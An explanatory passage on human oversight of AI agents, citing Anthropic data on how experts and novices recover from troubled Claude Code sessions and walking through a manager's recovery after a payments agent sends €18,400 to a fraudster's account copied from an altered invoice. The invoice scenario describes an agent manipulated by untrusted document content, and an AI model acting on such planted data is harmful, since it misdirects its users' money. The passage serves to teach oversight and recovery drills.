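Some errors will get through, and people differ in how well they recover from them. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that had run into trouble, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. After adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value, experts still achieved success backed by firm evidence in 15% of their troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

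"Expert" here means knowledgeable about the task, not necessarily skilled at programming. An accountant who has never written Python can be an expert at a reconciliation script if she knows the rules it must follow. The gap between experts and other users fits Bainbridge's argument that stepping in takes more skill than routine work. But the comparison is partly circular, because a model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. People who intervened well were therefore more likely to count as experts. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

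Recovery starts when the packaging supplier calls the manager to say that its €18,400 hasn't arrived. She should phone the bank first, because every hour of delay reduces the chance of getting the money back. Next she should cut off the agent's access to payments, since it may still be copying account numbers from invoices. Then she needs a list of every payment whose account number came from an invoice, because the fraudster may have altered more than one. She should restart the run only after she has checked those payments and moved the comparison with the register into the payment software.

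She will do this faster if she has practised it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that tests of oversight measure whether people detect a problem, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much mental effort it requires and how well they recover. Her employer could run such a test with a planted invoice and a payment that never reaches the bank, then measure how long she takes to stop the agent and check whether her list includes every payment that used an account number from an invoice.
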